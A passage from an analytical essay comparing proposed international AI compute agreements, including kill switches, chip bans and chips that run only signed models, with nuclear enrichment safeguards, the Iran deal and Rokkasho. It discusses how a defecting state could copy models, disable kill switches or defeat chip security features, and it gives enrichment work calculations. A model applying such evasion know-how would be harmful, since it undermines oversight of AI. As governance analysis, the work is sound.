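Davidson doubts that the rival would destroy the chips in time. Detection might take days, during which the defector could copy its model elsewhere, disable the kill switches, or send troops to defend the sites. Even if it acted quickly, the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the defector from soon rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the economy.

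A rival might therefore prefer to join the race. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage the punishment meant to enforce the agreement. If the United States defected and China retaliated, China would lose its own data centers, and its share of the world's computing power would drop from 20 to 8 percent. Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could let reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

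The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, or over 5 percent of its total value, which implies that each site is worth roughly $10 billion. Carrying out the threat by destroying 10 gigawatts of such data centers would therefore cost about $1 trillion, not counting losses to the businesses that depended on them.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and considers this useful, because nobody should destroy chips over a tariff and a government would do it only to stop something worse. He also concedes that a government which thought a rival's project was probably safe might not dare to act, and that the project would then go ahead. He thinks the world would still have gained several years to prepare. However, the stock of chips would also have grown during those years.

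### Who would strike first, and who would sign

Friedman argues that exposed data centers could invite preemption, seizure or destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons so that they can retaliate after an attack, which lets them wait before responding. A data center within a rival's reach lacks that protection, so its owner may feel pressure to use it before losing it.

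Governments would also lack a clear signal to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, points out that radar can detect missiles, while governments would have to rely on experts who disagree to recognise a dangerous AI project. A country could also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain if both countries lost their chips. The reserves would instead favour the United States, leaving it with ten times China's computing power. Either country could therefore have a reason to want the deal to fail.

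The same post criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, apart from presidents bargaining and making threats. A Plan A co-author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still thought the plan was better than the present situation.

Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Friedman says it might be hard to win support for because China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Congress, the courts and the owners of the data centers could all obstruct an American president who agreed to it. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that some would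 want the influence that comes with hosting the data centers. A host government with that influence would be one more party able to seize or destroy them.

### Stopping the growth of the stock

Davidson prefers banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. A party that left the agreement would then have to build its extra capacity from scratch. Governments could also allow more chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centers they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan", although he worries that new kinds of AI could break existing safety methods.

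Which choice is better for breakout time depends on how quickly software improves. If it keeps improving at the recent rate of threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall 27-fold in three years, more than cancelling the benefit of a frozen stock of chips. At 1.5-fold a year, it would fall only 3.4-fold over the same period.

The ban would be expensive from the first day. If the world added 30 million H100e of newer chips in 2026, they would draw about 25 gigawatts. By the Carnegie Endowment's estimate, delaying that much capacity by a year would cost around $125 billion, though this figure extrapolates from a single American site. Scarcity would also raise the value of existing chips, so their owners might welcome the ban, but chip makers would not. Under the ban, however, no country would have to expose its data centers to a rival, and the incentive to strike first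 would not grow each year with the stock of chips.

### Moving chips from research to serving

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, turned this request into a more specific proposal. Experts would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that posed severe risks. The government would then give companies that crossed those thresholds incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or making AI safer.

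IFP wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and opposes broad bans on new data centers, so this is probably the easiest of the plans to win support for. Companies could earn money with the chips they moved, and no country would have to place its data centers within a rival's reach. The incentive to strike first would be no greater than it is today.

IFP's proposal does almost nothing about an open breakout, because every chip would remain available for training. Kokotajlo suggests a similar American rule that would limit research to 20 percent of a lab's computing and might slow progress by a quarter to a half. For OpenAI's fleet of late 2025, this would have cut the research share from about 900,000 H100e to 350,000. A run of 10^27 FLOP on those chips would take 84 days instead of 32. If the rule lapsed, the lab could move the other chips back to research within days or weeks. IFP's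 proposal is better understood as a way to manage companies that obey the law. For a possible international agreement, IFP recommends developing verification technology.

### Requiring chips that run only approved models

An agreement could instead require that new chips can only serve approved models. In one version, the chip would check a model's weights for a regulator's digital signature and refuse to run any without one. Training changes the weights at every step, so the new ones would have no valid signature. The chip would also have to restrict which programs it runs, because a general-purpose chip could otherwise process unapproved weights as ordinary data.

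Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop strong security features for chips, and think engineers could add them to existing chips in another one or two years. That estimate assumes a state that tampers in secret and fears being caught. A state that has withdrawn openly has the chips and no longer needs to hide. Its engineers could spend months trying to defeat the security features, and a single successful method might unlock the whole fleet.

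Chips with fixed weights would avoid this weakness, though they could still produce training data. They would be less flexible, because every newly approved model would need new chips, including one that regulators wanted for its safety. Scientists and companies that use AI chips for other work would need exemptions, and each exemption would leave some general-purpose chips in service.

If neither side could convert its serving chips to training, neither would have much reason to attack them. Chip makers and cloud companies would probably resist a general mandate that chips be unable to train, but a rule for new chips alone would spare them from scrapping what they own. That rule would have to cover nearly all the chips added. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year for three years, about 94 percent of it would have to be unable to train for a breakout to take as long as it did at the start.

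## Comparison with civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in nuclear energy for decades. A plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and a plant that recycles spent reactor fuel separates plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects such plants, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that Iran would need a year to produce enough material for one bomb, a period known as the breakout time.

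### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235 (U-235), the form that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is about 1 percent heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent U-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 percent. An enrichment plant raises the share of U-235 by turning uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules outwards. Each centrifuge separates the two forms only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a chain called a cascade.

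Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The standard formula gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its fraction of U-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The work equals the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. To make 1 kg of uranium containing 5 percent uranium-235, with 0.3 percent in the waste, a plant needs 11.44 kg of natural uranium and discards 10.44 kg. Adding the product and waste terms and subtracting the feed term gives 2.65 + 60.23 − 55.68 = 7.2 SWU.

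The table applies the formula to 25 kg of U-235 in weapons-grade uranium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. It assumes that any enrichment beyond the starting level leaves waste no richer than natural uranium, which the plant can reuse as feed.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% |
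| Reactor fuel, 5% | 578 kg | 1,200 SWU | 78% |
| Enriched to 20% | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 92% |
| Enriched to 60% | 42 kg | 114 SWU | 98% |

Reactor fuel is already much of the way to weapons-grade uranium because the early stages of enrichment handle most of the material. By the time the uranium reaches 5 percent uranium-235, the plant has removed more than nine tenths of the original material, so the later stages have much less to process.

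A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that fuel to 5 percent takes about 144,000 SWU. A plant with that annual capacity could take enough uranium for one bomb from 5 to 90 percent in three days, since this requires only another 1,200 SWU. Its cascades would not reach 90 percent in their normal layout, so the operators would need extra days or weeks to rearrange them or run the uranium through again.

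### Reprocessing and the Rokkasho plant

Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it makes up about 1 percent of spent fuel. The fuel's intense radiation makes that plutonium very hard to handle. A reprocessing plant cuts up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Operators can then mix the two into new reactor fuel, known as mixed oxide (MOX) fuel. Separated plutonium needs no enrichment, so a reprocessing plant's ordinary output is closer to bomb material than an enrichment plant's.

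At its design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, Japan's unfinished Rokkasho plant would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium, according to *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so the plant would separate enough for more than two bombs a day.

The owner planned to finish Rokkasho in 1997 and has since moved the date 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The current deadline is the end of March 2027, and the prefecture's governor expects the owner to miss it too. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) reports a planned output of 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in late fiscal 2027, rising to 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030.

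Japan already has a large stock of plutonium from earlier reprocessing, much of it done in Europe. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for over 1,200 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 2025, so a state without nuclear weapons can hold a very large stock of bomb material under inspection for decades.

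The Cabinet Office publishes the size of this stock to the kilogram. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they measure and call the difference "material unaccounted for". In 2025 it was 3.2 kg at Japan's reprocessing facilities, out of nearly 3,800 kg. The difference can come from measurement errors or from plutonium that sticks to equipment.

But those facilities separated no plutonium that year. The IAEA's reference figure for measurement uncertainty at a working reprocessing plant is about 1 percent of the plutonium handled. At Rokkasho's design capacity, that would be 66 kg a year, enough for eight bombs. Accounting alone could miss a diversion, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and inspectors who stay at the plant.

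### How quickly the IAEA tries to detect a diversion

The IAEA uses three figures to set its inspection schedule. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could make one bomb. The IAEA's conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

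| Material | Significant quantity | IAEA conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other pure forms, including unused MOX | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

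"Highly enriched" here means 20 percent or more. For metal, the one-month goal is longer than the IAEA conversion time, so a state could have bomb parts before inspectors noticed the loss. The one-year goal for reactor fuel would be far too slow for a large enrichment plant, so inspectors visit such plants much more often.

An AI agreement could set its own inspection intervals in the same way, starting from how long a prohibited run would take.

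### How the Iran deal produced one year

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The Obama administration estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. Iran agreed to enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas (about 203 kg of uranium), enriched to at most 3.67 percent, for 15 years.

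Under these limits, the formula gives about a year. Analysts usually credit an IR-1 with 0.8 to 1 SWU a year. At 0.9, the permitted centrifuges could do about 4,550 SWU a year. The permitted stock already contained about 945 of the 5,360 SWU needed for one bomb, and the remaining 4,415 would have taken 11.6 months.

The stockpile limit mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. With the same 5,060 machines and about 840 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent, Iran would have had enough feed to skip the early stages. It would then have needed about 1,460 SWU, which the machines could have supplied in less than four months.

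The limits on Iran's enrichment plants caused little disruption because almost nobody depended on the plants. Iran's permitted centrifuges could make only about 3 percent of the fuel that one large reactor uses in a year, and Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's power station at Bushehr.

### What happened to the margin

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at "probably one or two weeks". Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) reported in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran's capacity was still growing that autumn.

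By June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The first bomb would take 114 SWU. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges permitted by the deal could do that in nine days, so returning to the deal's centrifuge limit at that point would have restored very little of the margin.

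Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade output at the damaged plants, according to a think tank cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) argues that the strikes seriously damaged international verification as well as Iran's program.

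Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed on new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and the war lasted until a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium.

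In late 2026, Iran still had its nuclear material and there was no final agreement. On November 12, Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

The IAEA can no longer estimate the size or location of the stock. It lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and has not known since then how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran declared one enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material.

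Nobody outside Iran can calculate its current breakout time with any confidence. If Iran can reach its uranium and has 1,000 working IR-1s, it would need six or seven weeks of enrichment for the first bomb. If it has no working centrifuges, it would first have to build some. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching, but inspectors cannot check. The IAEA's timeliness goal for this material is one month, but by December 2026 the agency had not verified the material for nearly 18 months.

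### The two kinds of plant compared

| | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptable plant | The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium | About 95% of AI chips or more can both serve and train |
| Stockpile | Partly enriched uranium and separated plutonium | Weights of existing models |
| Speed of reconfiguration | Days to weeks | Less than a day to three months, or longer if the site needs a new network |
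| Target quantity | 25 kg of U-235 or 8 kg of plutonium | No accepted figure |
| What inspectors can measure | Weight, radiation and traces of material | Power, network traffic and samples of calculations |
| Copying the product | Impossible | Quick and cheap |
| Number of sites | Four declared enrichment plants in Iran | 86 mapped sites worldwide, with less than half of all capacity |
| Commercial dependence | Reactors can run for a year or more on fuel they already have | Users lose service at once |

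An enrichment plant adds to its stockpile every day it makes reactor fuel, and each kilogram shortens the time a later breakout would take. A data center that serves users does almost none of the work of a future training run, unless someone keeps its output as training data. The stockpile that grows in this case is the number of chips. However, a frontier model's weights retain the work of past training, much as uranium enriched to 60 percent retains the work of past enrichment.

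### The case for the comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by 19 researchers at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, gives the best-known account of the analogy. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability, just as mines and mills supply uranium, which plants enrich to a low or high level. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders may be able to monitor them. A single chip corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data center to an enrichment plant.

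Sastry and colleagues find the analogy encouraging because governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons through export controls, inspections and careful records. They propose similar tracking for chips, from the factory to the data center. The chip supply chain may even be easier to control than the nuclear one, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

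In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes institutions to put this idea into practice. An international agency would check that countries regulate frontier training, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that give up nuclear weapons may receive civilian technology. Access to chips would give countries without a chip industry a strong reason to join. The United States and China have less to gain, because they already have millions of chips or can make their own.

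A secret AI site is also much harder to hide than a secret enrichment hall because it uses far more electricity. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb in a year takes an average of about 31 kW, less than one of the 49 kW racks at Meta's site. A secret AI project with 100,000 H100e would draw 100 to 200 MW, several thousand times as much. Older centrifuges are less efficient, but the gap would still be enormous. However, a party could divide its chips among several smaller sites.

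### The case against it

Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in the comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. Enriched uranium has fewer uses than a capable model, so its purpose is easier to infer. The most serious weakness is that a model's weights can be copied. Instructions for building a bomb are of limited use without the material, but a person with stolen weights can run the model without training it, on far fewer chips than training requires.

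As soon as training ends, the chips that trained a model can also run as many copies of it as they can hold. A state that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb still has to build the weapon, which could take months or more than a year. Other governments would not have that extra time to respond to a prohibited model.

The comparison is also weak on the target quantity. Some critics consider the IAEA's significant quantities several times too high, but plausible AI training targets differ by a factor of 20,000. The physics of uranium does not change, while the computation needed for a given AI capability has fallen threefold a year. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell that fast, 25 kg would become less than 3 kg in two years, and negotiators would have to keep tightening the limits on centrifuges just to preserve the original breakout time.

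Nuclear material leaves better evidence than computation does. In early 2023, IAEA inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Iran's Fordow plant, far above the 60 percent Iran had declared. The finding did not establish what had happened, but Iran had to explain it and blamed unintended fluctuations. A chip carries no comparable trace of the calculations it performed last month, so inspectors need records made during the run.

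Belfield's proposal depends on progress continuing to require ever larger and more visible training runs. He concedes that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would make it much less compelling. Both have since improved, although no published low-communication training run is close to frontier scale.

The nuclear record is mixed. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the rules developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and that North Korea got around them. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium it had separated from spent fuel. Other governments had almost four years of warning but did not stop it. A longer breakout time helps only if governments are willing to act during it.

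The analogy is useful for thinking about how capacity, stocks and inspection intervals determine warning time. It is much weaker as evidence that an AI agreement would last. Inspectors know how much uranium a bomb requires and can measure how much a state has, but they have no equivalent threshold for dangerous models and no comparable way to count what a state has.

### Capacity limits

Capacity limits could work for AI in principle, since removing chips lengthens a training run just as removing centrifuges slows enrichment. But the limit needed for a similar margin would be very low. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least a year only if the party had no more than about 80,000 H100e, which is less than 5 percent of OpenAI's fleet in late 2025. Iran kept about a quarter of its centrifuges running under the nuclear deal, and the cuts did not interrupt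 anyone's electricity supply.

A limit this low would end most existing AI services unless they moved to chips that cannot train.

The limit on enriched uranium stockpiles has no good equivalent for AI models. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, and inspectors could weigh what remained, but a lab could hand over the weights of its best model and keep a copy. An agreement can still limit further training of old models, as the MIRI draft does, but inspectors cannot verify that a party no longer has them.

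### Multinational ownership

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco, one of the world's largest enrichment companies, in the early 1970s. Because the partners share ownership and staff, none can easily divert a plant without the others noticing. A jointly owned data center could offer the same protection, since foreign engineers would be well placed to notice a sudden switch to training. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies share a frontier training project, though mainly to make such training safer and more legitimate.

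Shared ownership protects a plant better than it protects knowledge. In the 1970s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for Urenco. Pakistan used them for its bomb program, and his network later sold the technology abroad. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on those designs. A jointly owned AI laboratory would face the same danger with its model weights, which are easier to take and useful immediately. The host government could also seize the site, as under Plan A.

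Guaranteed supply may be easier to adapt to AI. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan so that countries can rely on imported fuel without building enrichment plants. An AI agreement could similarly guarantee access to approved models. Users would need only an internet connection, and the chips could stay in a few inspected countries. Governments might still refuse to depend on foreign suppliers for such an important service.

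### Continuous monitoring

The Iran deal combined inspectors' visits with permanent monitoring equipment, including instruments that measured the enrichment level at the Natanz plant. It also let inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge parts, so that Iran could not easily equip a secret plant. Inspectors of AI training would similarly need records from chip factories as well as readings from data centers.

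A gap in those records can be impossible to fill later. After more than five years without access to Iran's workshops, the IAEA cannot reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made. If inspectors lost track of new chips for even one year, more than half of the stock could be uncounted at recent growth rates. The parties to an agreement should therefore start recording new chips as early as possible, even if they can't reliably check how the chips are used until later.

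Much of the nuclear monitoring equipment measures nuclear material, so it has no use in a data center. The network taps and other tools that would replace it are far less mature.

### Plant design that slows misuse

Engineers can also design a plant so that misuse takes longer. Rokkasho mixes its plutonium with uranium before turning it into powder, so its final product is never pure plutonium. But the IAEA gives the mixture the same conversion time as pure plutonium powder, one to three weeks, so the design adds little warning. Some changes under the Iran deal went further. Iran made the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak unusable by filling it with concrete.

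Data centers may offer more room for this approach. Restoring a large site's back-end network, for example, would take longer than the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn separated plutonium into bomb parts. Chips that can only serve models would make conversion even harder. Uranium enrichment has no comparable option, because any centrifuge that can make reactor fuel can also help make weapons-grade uranium.
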